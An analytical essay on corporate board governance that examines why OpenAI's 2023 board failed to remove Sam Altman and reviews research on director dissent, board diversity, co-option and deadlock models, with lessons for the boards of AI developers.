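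In May 2026, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The jury was advisory, but KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether its board had been right to dismiss Altman. Even a verdict for Musk would have revealed little about the dismissal, because his case was about the company's change from a charity into a business.

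### Did the directors disagree too much?

The empty seats are the best evidence that the board's disagreements affected the outcome. If the board had agreed on three new members, a motion to dismiss Altman would have needed five votes, and the evidence would have had to convince at least one newcomer.

The four board members who voted to dismiss Altman agreed with one another, and the two most likely to object, Altman and Brockman, weren't there. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in their experiments that groups whose members all start out favouring the same option rarely discover that it is a bad one. Nobody on the board seems to have argued hard that staff would revolt, that Murati might not cooperate or that Microsoft would offer everyone a job.

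The four also shared much of their evidence. Suppose four directors each judge such questions correctly 65% of the time, and that dismissal was as likely to be right as wrong before anyone considered the evidence. If the four reached their conclusions independently, there would be a 92% chance that their unanimous vote was right. If they all simply believed the same memo, the chance would still be 65%. The real situation was probably in between, because the directors also had their own experiences of Altman. Toner hadn't been told about ChatGPT, for example, and McCauley believed that he had misquoted her.

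Disagreement hurt the board before November, but the board had too little of it when it decided to fire Altman. A different director might have helped with both problems, but only if Altman's critics trusted that person and the person was still willing to argue with them. That director could have proposed suspending Altman while outside lawyers investigated, which would have taken four votes, the same number as firing him.

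### Did they lack experience?

Sutskever thought the old board was inexperienced, and the new board looks like an attempt to correct that. Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo had all led large organisations or been senior executives in them. People with that background would probably have insisted on a prepared explanation, a committed successor and a call to Microsoft before announcing Altman's firing.

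The old directors did have experience in technology, though. D'Angelo had run Quora for years and had been a senior executive at Facebook. Sutskever had worked with OpenAI's researchers since the company began, but still misjudged their reaction. The gap in the board's experience was narrower than a list of professions would suggest. Like most people on any board, the four don't seem to have known how to remove a popular founder.

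Fan and Nguyen's complaint about the board's links to effective altruism explains less of its failure. Toner and McCauley cast half the votes to dismiss Altman, but they could not have dismissed him without D'Angelo and Sutskever.

More experienced directors might also have kept Altman. Willison quotes the New York Times report that a senior scientist and several colleagues, who later left to found Anthropic, tried and failed to get the board to push Altman out. OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 lists eight directors, including Hoffman and Zilis. If that board heard the complaint, then D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever, who are also listed, were directors during that earlier attempt, and they were three of the four who dismissed Altman in 2023.

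This suggests that the number of other directors mattered more than any change in the outlook of the four. It doesn't prove it, because the scientists' evidence may have been weaker and the three directors may have changed their minds in the meantime. The larger board was not necessarily wiser, because if Altman was misleading his colleagues, it missed a chance to deal with the problem while the company was small.

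### Did they know too little?

The directors believed they couldn't supervise a chief executive whose reports they didn't trust, and they had no staff to check those reports. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto reports that this leaves no clear-cut way to test their safety, so a director would have found even an accurate report hard to judge.

Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards offers a more charitable explanation, that Altman may have told the directors little because he expected them to interfere. The theory predicts that a chief executive will tell a friendly board more. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT without consulting the board, the board had nine members, most of them friendly with Altman by Sutskever's account. Altman may have seen ChatGPT as a minor research release that directors didn't need to know about, in which case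 he wasn't hiding anything.

Poor information better explains why the four directors lost confidence in Altman than why they handled his dismissal so badly. By November they had a long memo, several possible witnesses and the legal power to hire investigators, but they didn't use them. WilmerHale criticised the lack of a full inquiry, and Sutskever's testimony supports that criticism.

The four directors who fired Altman had a reason to hurry, since an inquiry might have alerted him while he was trying to remove Toner. Secrecy protected their majority but prevented them from testing their evidence. A board with nine members and an independent chair would have had more time, because losing one director wouldn't have changed who controlled it. It could also have had its own lawyer or investigator. That would have helped more than replacing any of the four with a cleverer person who depended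 on the same executives.

### Did they have too little leverage?

Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for the reversal. The directors had the votes and the legal right to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale confirmed, but they lost because other people controlled what the company needed to survive. An engineer who resigns alone gives up colleagues, projects and perhaps valuable shares. Microsoft's offer meant that hundreds of engineers could leave together and continue the same work under Altman, so they risked little by threatening to resign, and the threat was credible.

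Different directors couldn't have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Sutskever was the kind of respected insider one might add to a board to win over staff, and he signed their letter threatening to quit. A director from Microsoft might have warned the others what would happen, but would probably have opposed the dismissal or told Nadella about it. Either might have spared the company a crisis, but would also have given an investor a say over whom a charity could dismiss.

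The directors still had some leverage. When they gave in, they kept Altman and Brockman off the new board at first, kept D'Angelo on it, and refused to sign a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. But they had wasted some of their leverage before the staff letter existed. If Murati had agreed in advance to defend the decision, and the directors had published two or three provable examples to support it, some employees might have hesitated. The board would have needed only enough employees to keep the company running while it searched for a new chief executive.

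### What one case can prove

Outsiders can't say with confidence whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. If he repeatedly misled the directors, their decision was justified. If he didn't, the staff and Microsoft corrected a serious mistake. Either way, the process was poor because the directors didn't hear his side.

The explanations also overlap. The directors' thin evidence made it harder to explain themselves in public, the lack of an explanation angered the staff, and the staff's anger gave Microsoft a chance to intervene. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed, and no comparable board has dismissed a famous AI founder with better preparation.

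The board's failure should only slightly change anyone's mind about which theory of boards is right. Suppose one theory predicted that directors in this position would fail 60% of the time, and a rival theory predicted 40%. A reader who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should now favour the first by 60 to 40. Most theories of boards make less precise predictions than these.

The board is also hard to classify. Its six directors held quite different opinions and no one person could outvote the rest, so on paper it was close to a deliberative board. But Altman and his executives controlled most of what the directors could learn, which made it lopsided in information. In its last month it was also lopsided in votes, because four directors had formed a majority and stopped consulting the other two.

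## What studies of real boards find about diversity and dissent

OpenAI's board is a single case, but researchers have studied the boards of thousands of ordinary companies. Most researchers can see only who sits on a board and how the company performs, so they have to infer what happens in the boardroom. A few have had access to directors' votes or the minutes of board meetings.

### How often directors vote no

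*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of complete minutes from each of 11 companies in which the Israeli government owned a large stake. The minutes record what each person said. The paper classifies 2,459 decisions and updates from 402 board and committee meetings held between 2007 and 2009.

| What the board did | How often |
|---|---|
| Saw more than one option | 1% of decisions |
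| Rejected or changed the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Voted without unanimity | 3.3% of decisions |
| Asked for more information | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |

Directors rarely opposed the chief executive in a vote, and on business questions they did so only 1% of the time. But the minutes show they often disagreed beforehand, and many of those in the minority then voted with the majority. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

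Two of the boards, for example, thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded deep cuts. The other approved the budget after its chief executive said that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors on both boards had held the same opinion, but a count of votes would show conflict on only one of them.

Each additional director present at a meeting raised the likelihood of a vote against the chief executive's proposal by about 20%, which is only half a percentage point because the base rate was 2.5%.

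Eleven companies in one small country are a narrow sample. Government ministers chose the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out anything that directors and the chief executive settled in private.

A much larger sample comes from China, where listed companies have had to disclose how independent directors vote since 2004. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected all 859 proposals up to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. They estimate that such dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings. Usually only one director objected.

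Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with other directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies can't explain the results. Younger directors and those with better reputations dissented more. Lawyers were the most likely to object, and people who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors who came from the same city or province as the company's leaders, or had studied or worked with them, objected less.

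Directors also dissented less when they could still be reappointed. Chinese independent directors can serve two three-year terms at a company, and those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues facing the same proposal. Anthropic's trustees, who come up for reappointment every year, might feel a similar pressure more often.

### What a lone objection achieves

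In the Chinese sample, 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. That is unsurprising, since independent directors typically held about a third of the seats and managers or large shareholders set the agenda.

The objections still had consequences outside the boardroom. News coverage jumped, and share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement. New bank loans, which averaged 26.7% of a company's assets, fell by 4.9 percentage points over the following year. Regulators almost always opened an investigation. An outvoted Chinese director could therefore warn people who had more power than the board. American companies don't publish directors' votes, so an outvoted director at an AI developer may have to resign or leak the disagreement to have the same effect.

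Counts of objections also leave out the proposals that managers never made. Jiang and colleagues found that the higher dissent rate among second-term directors disappeared when the comparison included different companies and proposals. They think managers hold back doubtful proposals when directors seem ready to object. If so, a board could influence a company a great deal without voting against any proposals.

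Companies reappointed 44.6% of the directors who dissented, compared with 55.6% of those who didn't. Jiang and colleagues found that the dissenters later gained seats at other companies, but *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant Chinese directors lost seats and got no long-run reward. The two studies define vigilance differently, which may partly explain why their findings differ. Fear of punishment can also encourage dissent. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors voted against management more often after a regulator punished someone in their network for negligence.

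American directors also seem to know that dissent can hurt a director's career. One participant in the Columbia workshop told Krishnamachari and colleagues that the first board seat is the hardest to get, and "you don't get it by being a pitbull".

### Directors who share the chief executive's politics

Researchers can't easily measure a director's philosophy, but Americans' political donations are public. Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014), in *Birds of a feather*, used donations to measure how closely chief executives and independent directors matched politically at 2,695 American companies between 1996 and 2009. Companies with closer matches had lower valuations and profits, were less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly, and were more likely to commit accounting fraud.

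Political similarity between a board and its chief executive may have a small effect on fraud. The Conference Board's *When the Board Agrees with the CEO's Politics, Oversight Suffers* (2014) summarises the effect as a 3% rise in the probability of high-profile fraud for a small increase in similarity. If that rise is relative, a 2% chance of fraud would become 2.06%. The effects were strongest on small boards that dealt with the chief executive often, and many young companies have boards like this.

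These results favour a board with differing outlooks, but Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity Breeds Trust*, found that political similarity also has a benefit. Among American companies from 2000 to 2019, crash risk, a measure of how prone a share price is to sudden large falls, was lower when the directors shared the chief executive's politics. Such falls can happen when managers hide bad news until they no longer can.

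Dasgupta and colleagues couldn't observe conversations, so they looked for signs that chief executives had shared bad news. When directors and the chief executive were politically similar, their returns on large purchases of the company's shares were closer, as one would expect if they had more of the same information. These companies were also more likely to sell poor acquisitions within three years and to admit losses on assets that had fallen in value.

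The researchers tested for cause and effect using the expansion of Sinclair, a conservative owner of local television stations. When Sinclair bought a station in a director's county, the director's donations shifted toward Republicans, but chief executives' donations didn't shift significantly. The purchases therefore changed how closely some boards matched their chief executives politically, for reasons that probably had little to do with the companies. In this test, greater political similarity between a board and its chief executive was still linked to lower crash risk.

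But similarity lowered crash risk only where outsiders could put pressure on managers, either because large institutions owned much of the stock or because the company had few legal defences against its shareholders. It didn't reduce the value of those companies. In other companies, it lowered value and protected chief executives with poor results.

This supports Adams and Ferreira's idea that executives tell a friendly board more. But even a chief executive who expects sympathy has little reason to admit a problem early if nobody will punish a disaster later.

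### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A director may also go easy on a chief executive who helped choose them. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) classed directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. These directors made up 47% of the average board in a sample of large, medium and small American listed companies from 1996 to 2010.

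Chief executives are usually more likely to lose their jobs when results are worse. Coles and colleagues found that this link was about two-thirds weaker when the share of co-opted directors, those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more and spent more on buildings and equipment. The share of directors who met the formal test of independence explained little, but oversight was stricter where more of the independent directors had joined before the chief executive took office.

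A change in stock exchange rules helped the researchers separate cause from effect. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the exchanges tried to make boards tougher by requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies without one had to recruit many directors quickly. Because these directors joined under the current chief executive, some boards became more co-opted. The results at those companies were broadly the same as in the main study.

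Its main weakness is that outsiders seldom know who was fired. Coles and colleagues treated any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's minutes show that at least two of the four departures in their sample looked voluntary even though the board had pushed the person out.

OpenAI's 2023 board only partly fits the pattern. Adam D'Angelo joined it a year before Sam Altman became chief executive and Helen Toner joined two years after, yet both voted to dismiss him.

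A mix of long-serving and newer directors may help more than a board full of either. *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness* (2018) reports that boards whose members had served for different lengths of time tied the chief executive's job more closely to performance. Jiang and colleagues found that dissent was more common on such boards in China. Neither result shows that the dissenters were right, but the same pattern in two countries with such different companies is encouraging.

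Long shared service isn't always harmful, however. Companies whose directors have served together for years tend to be worth less if their business changes quickly, perhaps because the directors fall into groupthink. They tend to be worth more if the business is complex, perhaps because the directors coordinate better. AI developers are both fast-changing and complex, so either effect could be larger.

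### Do mixed backgrounds make a company steadier?

Two well-known studies of directors' backgrounds appear to contradict each other. Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2018) combined differences in sex, age, ethnicity, education, financial expertise and board experience into a single index, and found that American companies with more diverse boards had less volatile share prices and performed better. Giannetti and Zhao (2019) measured diversity by directors' ancestral origins and found that companies with more diverse boards had more volatile performance. Those boards also met more often and made less predictable decisions.

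Both studies could be right, partly because they measured different kinds of diversity. A board's members can differ in age and financial training but have similar ancestry, or the reverse. Differences in ancestry may also correspond more closely to differences in values, which are harder for a board to settle than differences in expertise.

The effect of diversity also depends on the kind of decision. Suppose seven directors each estimate the right research budget, with a typical error of $100 million, and the company adopts their average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they think alike, the average will typically be off by about $91 million. If the correlation is only 0.2, the typical error of the average falls to about $56 million. Diversity makes the company steadier here because opposite mistakes cancel out.

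A mix of opinions can instead make a company more erratic when the decision is yes or no, such as whether to build a data centre, because directors can't average their views. A like-minded board might approve the project seven to none and keep approving it for years, while a diverse board might approve it four to three and then cancel it when one supporter retires.

The findings also conflict less than they first appear to. Bernile and colleagues traced the lower risk mainly to steadier and more cautious financial policies, but also found that companies with diverse boards spent more on research. Giannetti and Zhao found that these companies had more patents and strategies less like their competitors'. An AI developer with a diverse board might therefore borrow less while trying more unusual research, and someone worried about dangerous models would care more about the research than the borrowing.

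Other evidence favours directors with something in common. Since 2009, American companies have had to disclose which skills or experience led them to choose each director. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren used these disclosures and found that companies performed better when their directors' skills overlapped more. One possible reason is that specialists add little to a discussion when no other director can understand them.

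### Averages close to zero

Because results conflict, researchers often use meta-analysis, which pools the findings of many studies. Dalton, Daily, Ellstrand and Johnson (1998) did this with 54 studies of board composition and found little sign that the proportion of outside directors was related to financial performance.

Post and Byron (2015) combined the results of 140 studies of women on boards. The average correlation between women's share of seats and accounting profits was 0.047, which accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in profits. The correlation with stock market performance was even closer to zero. Boards with more women were somewhat more active in monitoring managers and in strategy. Based on these results, a company has no financial reason to avoid appointing women and hardly any reason to expect higher profits from appointing them.

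A meta-analysis can also find that outside directors have an average effect near zero when large gains at some companies cancel out large losses at others. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that had to add outside directors under the new American rules. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where learning about it was hard. They judged this difficulty partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how far off the analysts' forecasts were.

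Profit may also be the wrong thing to measure. Neville, Byron, Post and Ward (2019) pooled studies of corporate misconduct from many countries and found somewhat less of it at companies with more independent boards. Preventing misconduct is closer to what people want from the board of an AI developer, although researchers can count only misconduct that is discovered.

### Did the board shape the company, or the company the board?

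Companies don't choose directors at random. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) found that American companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors who already had ties to the chief executive. If such a company later did badly, those directors might be to blame, or the chief executive might have been powerful enough to make the same bad decisions under any board.

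Directors also choose whether to stay on a board, and a new chief executive's politics influence which ones do, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Incoming CEO's Political Views May Drive Director Departure in a Firm*. Those who stay may change too. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, followed executives at 823 American companies from 2000 to 2022 and found that management teams under strongly partisan chief executives became more alike politically. Hudson studied managers, not directors, but a board could drift in the same way. A researcher who counts the board's opinions afterward may be measuring a result of the chief executive's influence rather than a cause of it.

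Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as industry. It doesn't help when the board and the company's fortunes change together, as they would if a company recruited critics because it was in trouble. Natural experiments come closer to solving this problem, because something other than the company's own choice changes the board, as with Sinclair's purchases. Bernile and colleagues used the variety of potential directors who lived a direct flight away from a company's headquarters.

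Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) found that share prices fell by about 0.85% on average when an independent director died unexpectedly. Since nobody chose the timing of these deaths, the drop is fairly good evidence that investors valued those directors, though they may have valued a director's contacts or experience as much as their independence.

The most disputed natural experiment comes from Norway, where a minister unexpectedly announced in 2002 that women would have to hold about 40% of board seats at listed companies. Ahern and Dittmar (2012) found that companies with no women directors lost about 3.5% of their value at the announcement, while those with at least one lost almost nothing. They attributed the later decline in value mainly to younger and less experienced boards. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022) reanalyzed the data, allowing for the tendency of Norwegian share prices to move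 together, and found no reliable loss.

Even if Ahern and Dittmar were right, the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of diversity. The law changed directors' sex, age and experience at once, and companies had to find many new people within a few years. That is quite different from a developer spending three years looking for one director with an unusual outlook.

### Different people and different opinions

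Most of these studies measure board members' personal characteristics, but someone who wants a deliberative board cares whether its members think differently. Both are called diversity, which makes them easier to confuse.

The available evidence suggests that diversity is a poor substitute for dissent. Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether crash risk was affected by directors resembling the chief executive in sex, age, race, industry experience or home county. None of these similarities had a significant effect, while sharing the chief executive's politics still did. In China, Jiang and colleagues found that a board's diversity didn't predict whether any director would dissent, except for diversity in length of service.

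A company may still want women or ethnic minorities on its board because excluding them is unfair, or because it would otherwise overlook good candidates. But it can't assume that including them will lead the board to debate whether to release a model.

Political donations are a better but still crude guide to opinion. Two directors who both give to Democrats may disagree about AI, with one expecting a catastrophe within ten years and the other regarding such fears as marketing. Similarly, the directors who let OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra could have disagreed about American politics and still agreed on what the model's safety tests meant.

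*Do Boards Have Style?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study that followed individual directors from one company to another to identify a personal style. It says few others have explored the subject because the evidence is hard to get. Even a reliable measure of style would come from ordinary corporate decisions, so it would be a poor guide to how much risk to the public a director would accept.

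### How far the results carry to AI developers

There will never be enough AI companies for a study of this kind. If the effect of board composition at these companies were as small as the correlation of 0.047 that Post and Byron found, a researcher would need about 3,500 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models. A much larger effect might show up in so small a group, but many chance correlations would too.

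Their ownership also makes some standard measures unreliable. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive since its founding, so Coles and colleagues would count every director appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust as co-opted, even though the trustees chose them. The measure would put them in the same category as any directors Elon Musk has added at SpaceX.

A bigger problem is that most of these researchers judged boards by profits or share prices. If a mixed board blocked a model that would have earned billions and helped criminals attack hospitals, the board might look like a failure by either measure. The findings on fraud, misconduct and hidden bad news are more useful, because a chief executive who hides a loss from directors might hide a failed safety test in a similar way.

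Duchin and colleagues' result is probably the most troubling for anyone who wants to fill an AI developer's board with outsiders. Learning what a new model can do is difficult even for the engineers who built it. If that difficulty has the same effect as it did in their sample, adding outside directors without giving them staff or independent test results could make decisions worse. They measured financial performance, so outsiders might still reduce harm to the public, but only if they understand the evidence.

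Dasgupta and colleagues found that at some companies, political similarity protected the chief executive and did not reduce crash risk. SpaceX and Meta are closest to those companies because shareholders can't remove Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Like-minded directors might therefore be a worse choice there than at a company whose chief executive could lose the job. At OpenAI, the threat of dismissal would have to come from the Foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's.

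## How a board can disagree without deadlock

A company that recruits directors with differing outlooks risks having a board that can't agree. In a 2014 survey, 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues in the boardroom, and 30% had seen a dispute that threatened the company's survival. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites these figures and tries to explain why directors sometimes keep a policy or a chief executive that all of them think is worse than an available alternative.

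### Blocking a change that everyone prefers

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two directors, Omar and Ruth, must both agree to any change. The current policy is worth 1 to each of them per meeting. At the first meeting, they can switch to option A, which is worth 5 to Omar and 2 to Ruth. At the second meeting, they can switch to option B, which is worth 2 to Omar and 5 to Ruth. Whatever they choose stays in force until they replace it.

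If A passes, Omar will block B, because B would take him from 5 to 2. Ruth then gets 2 at each meeting. If Ruth blocks A instead, they both get 1 at the first meeting, and Omar accepts B at the second because 2 is better than 1.

| What happens | Omar's total | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|
| A passes, then Omar blocks B | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Ruth blocks A, then B passes | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

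Ruth therefore blocks A, although she and Omar both prefer it to the present policy. She objects only because he would like A too much to give it up later. She gains 2 by blocking it, and he loses 7.

If Ruth served for only one meeting, she would vote for A, because she would get 2 from it and 1 from blocking it. The deadlock also disappears if the two rank the options alike. Suppose B were worth 6 to Omar and still 5 to Ruth, so both liked it best. Omar would let B replace A, so Ruth would get 2 + 5 = 7 by voting for A and 1 + 5 = 6 by blocking it.

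They could also agree that A will expire after one meeting. The present policy would then return, both would vote for B, and each would end up with 7.

### The model behind the example

Donaldson and colleagues mostly study boards of three or more directors who decide by majority vote, so nobody has a veto. In their model, the board meets twice and considers one alternative each time. Every policy has a value between 0 and 1 that all the directors and shareholders care about. Some policies also give a bonus to directors who favour that type, because they would benefit personally or sincerely believe it would work better. A board is "diverse" if no majority shares a favourite type and "aligned" if one does.

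At the last meeting, a diverse board always chooses the more valuable policy, since most directors have no special attachment to either. At the first meeting, each director therefore knows that her own favourite can win later only if it is better than whatever is already in place. This gives her a reason to keep something weak in place. When neither policy on offer is a pivotal director's favourite, the board keeps the worse one if:

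p × b ≥ 1/d + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Here p is the chance that a given director's favourite type comes up next, b is the bonus, and d is how much the second meeting matters compared with the first. The present policy is worth v₀ and the alternative is worth v₁.

Suppose the present policy is worth 0.2, the alternative 0.6 and the bonus 4. Each director's favourite has a 30% chance of coming up, and the second meeting counts double. The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.9, so the directors keep the present policy. If both meetings counted equally, the right side would rise to 1.4 and they would switch.

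A bonus of 4 is very large when the best possible policy is worth 1. But with three directors, p can't exceed one third, so if both meetings count equally, the board deadlocks only if the bonus is more than 3. The model therefore describes a board with deep factions better than one with ordinary differences of opinion. An AI developer's board might have such factions if some directors think a release could kill millions of people and others think a delay could.

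The same condition can also make a board change too much. Directors may replace the present policy with a worse one because they expect the worse one to be easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues call this "anti-deadlock" and suggest it might explain why some boards dismiss a chief executive before finding a new one.

### Diversity, tenure and appointments

In this model, an aligned board never deadlocks because its majority knows it will still be the majority at the next meeting. It chooses what it prefers, which sometimes hurts shareholders. But agreeing on the wrong thing can be better than not agreeing at all, as Piacentino explains in Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* (2021). Shareholders do better with a diverse board when directors' biases are small and with an aligned board when those biases are large.

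That claim is much less convincing for the release of a dangerous AI model than for a dividend. The directors in the theory can replace any bad policy at the next meeting, but a release can be irreversible. A like-minded board that wrongly approved such a release could do far more harm than a diverse board that kept delaying it.

Longer terms make deadlock more likely because directors have more future votes to protect. Appointment powers matter for the same reason. Suppose three directors favour different policies and the board is about to gain two seats. If shareholders fill the seats, the board stays diverse. If one of the directors fills them with allies, that director will control three of the five votes. A director who expects a majority soon has less need to keep a weak policy in place now.

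Donaldson and colleagues conclude that shareholders should sometimes let the existing directors choose new ones, but only as often as needed to prevent deadlock. In their numerical example, the board stops blocking the better policy once there is a 62.5% chance that directors, rather than shareholders, will fill the seats, provided that two of the three directors share this power equally. The third needs no say in appointments, because two votes are enough to pass the policy. The drawback is that the new majority may later choose a bad policy that it favors.

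Some research on real companies offers indirect evidence of deadlock. It found that boards with more varied professional backgrounds made fewer divestitures and reorganisations. But a board would also change slowly if its directors sincerely disagreed about what to do, or if the company didn't need to change.

### Uber's search for a chief executive

Donaldson and colleagues illustrate their theory with Uber, which spent part of 2017 without a chief executive. Travis Kalanick had given up the job but was still one of the eight directors. Bloomberg reported that some people said he would prefer a weak successor because that would improve his chances of coming back.

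Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew and said the board was "still too fractured to make progress". Some directors had opposed her because of her ties to Benchmark, a venture capital firm with a seat on the board. This fits the theory's prediction that directors will resist a candidate whom a powerful colleague especially likes, because that colleague will protect the candidate later. Another early shareholder accused Benchmark's director of holding up the search to bargain over board seats.

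Most of this is second-hand testimony about other people's motives. The directors who opposed Whitman may have thought that someone close to Benchmark would run the company badly. Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi at the end of August, so the board did eventually agree. Still, it is hard to believe that directors preferred having no chief executive to hiring any of the candidates they turned down.

### When the threat of deadlock helps

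*When Does Board Diversity Benefit Shareholders?* (Ljungqvist and Raff, 2020) argues that the danger of deadlock can be useful because it makes directors research their decisions. In the paper's model, two directors must choose between two strategies, only one of which will work. Each can put effort into finding out which one. Both also receive, without any effort, a report that is right more often than not. If they vote differently, one of them is picked at random to make the choice.

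On a diverse board, the directors lean in opposite directions. If either finds proof, both accept it, because the company has too much to lose. If they have only the free report, the director who leans against it holds out and the board deadlocks. Both know this in advance, so they research harder.

Suppose the right strategy is worth 10 to the company, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the free report is right 60% of the time. A director gains 8 from getting their way, and every director loses 4 in reputation if the board goes against the best evidence. With the cost of research set at 8, each director's chance of finding the answer is L/(8 + L), where L is what that director expects to lose if nobody finds it.

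| Board | L | Chance that each director finds the answer | Chance that at least one does | Company's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors with no leanings | 4 | 33% | 56% | 8.2 |
| Directors with opposite leanings | 7 | 47% | 72% | 8.6 |
| Directors who lean the same way | 3 | 27% | 47% | 7.4 |

The like-minded directors do the least research because, without proof, they can both follow their shared preference. The directors with no leanings make the best use of the free report, but they are less diligent because they know they can fall back on it. A divided board does better than a neutral one only if the free report is poor, research is easy enough and directors care enough about their reputations.

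Disagreement can backfire if directors can't check one another's findings. A director who reports proof for what she already wanted to do will sound as though she is making it up, so her colleague may ignore her, which gives her less reason to look for proof. Ljungqvist and Raff find that a like-minded board does better than a divided one when trust breaks down like this. An AI developer's directors might therefore benefit from disagreeing about a safety test that both sides can have engineers repeat, but not about what somebody heard privately from a researcher.

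The two theories are compatible because Ljungqvist and Raff study a single decision, while Ruth's reason for blocking A depends on a later one. A divided board could research a question thoroughly and still deadlock because its members are thinking about the next vote. Neither model has been tested directly on real boards, and both count only value to shareholders.

When an AI developer's board deadlocks over whether to release a model, managers can still release it unless the rules require the board's approval. A company that wanted deadlock to favour caution could require approval for its few most dangerous decisions and leave the rest to managers, though deadlock would then block some good products.

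Ljungqvist and Raff also warn that rules for resolving deadlock may be undesirable, because a board that can always settle a dispute quickly has less reason to investigate it. The rules below should therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the harm from disagreement.

### Odd numbers and tie-breakers

The simplest precaution is an odd number of seats, which a guide for start-ups in the National Law Review recommends to avoid tied votes. Applied Cleantech, a company that recovered useful materials from sewage, had a board of six under an agreement between its investors and its founder, Refael Aharon. Aharon could fill three of the seats but for years filled only two. In 2016 he feared that the other three directors had united against him, so he gave the last seat to his brother-in-law. The board soon split three to three on several critical questions. In the resulting lawsuit, *Kleinberg, et al.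 v. Aharon, et al*, the Delaware judge, Laster (2017), agreed to appoint a custodian to break the deadlock.

An odd number of seats is easy to arrange, but one resignation, illness or conflict of interest makes the number of voters even. An odd number also wouldn't prevent the deadlock that Donaldson and colleagues describe, which can occur with three directors and no ties.

Many start-ups go further and give the deciding vote to someone outside both camps. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) tracked the boards of 7,780 American companies that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. After the second round of funding, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. The law didn't require the independent director, and the companies could have taken an outsider's advice without giving that person a vote.

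Broughman (2013), in *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance*, compares the arrangement to a form of arbitration in which each side makes a final offer and the arbitrator must pick one. Suppose a founder wants to list the company's shares in four years, the investors want to list them now, and the independent director thinks two years would be best. If the founder insists on four years, the investors can win by proposing one year. Both sides therefore have a reason to move towards two years before anyone votes.

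Ewens and Malenko found that tie-breakers were more common where one would expect conflict. When a company's first investors included a firm with a record of replacing chief executives, its board was about 19% more likely to have a tie-breaker (roughly 21% of boards instead of 18%). Tie-breakers were less common when the investors had backed the same founder or chief executive before. Independent directors who joined before investors took control were less likely to have past ties to either side.

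These correlations show what founders and investors want, not whether their boards make better decisions. Shared control also tends to be temporary. When it ended, control went to the investors 85% of the time.

A tie-breaker also concentrates power in one person, whom both sides will try to win over. An AI developer would have to decide which sides choose that person. A director acceptable to both founders and investors might still care little about the public, so a mission trust or nonprofit parent would need a say. Stricter legal duties might not help, since *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (Broughman, 2010) argues that they could undermine the tie-breaker's role.

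### Deadlines for empty seats

An empty board seat can give one side an advantage in a dispute. Aharon kept one in reserve until he needed a vote. At OpenAI, directors who couldn't agree on new colleagues left seats unfilled until the board was small enough for four people to dismiss the chief executive. A board could give itself 90 days to fill a vacancy, after which somebody else would choose the new director.

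Who makes the appointment if the board misses its deadline matters more than how many days the board has. If a board is split three to three and the founder makes the appointment after day 90, the founder's allies only have to reject every candidate until then. A better default would leave both sides unsure of the result, which would give them a reason to compromise before the deadline. For example, a name could be drawn by lot from a list that the full board approved before the dispute.

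Nobody has compared boards with and without such deadlines, so the evidence for them comes from theory and from cases like these two. Courts already provide a default of last resort, since most American states have laws for deadlocked companies that often let a judge dissolve the company. A deadline is much less drastic, but it could still push a board into accepting a mediocre director, who might stay for years.

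### Time limits on directors and decisions

The model supports term limits, because Ruth votes for A if she won't be there for the second meeting. Britain, France, Singapore and other countries have some form of limit for independent directors, though mainly out of concern that long-serving directors grow too close to managers. In the model, directors' votes depend on how long they expect to stay, not how long they have served. A renewable term may therefore do little, because a director who expects another still has later votes to think about. Renewal can also discourage dissent, as it seems to among Chinese independent directors. A single term of perhaps five or six years would avoid both problems.

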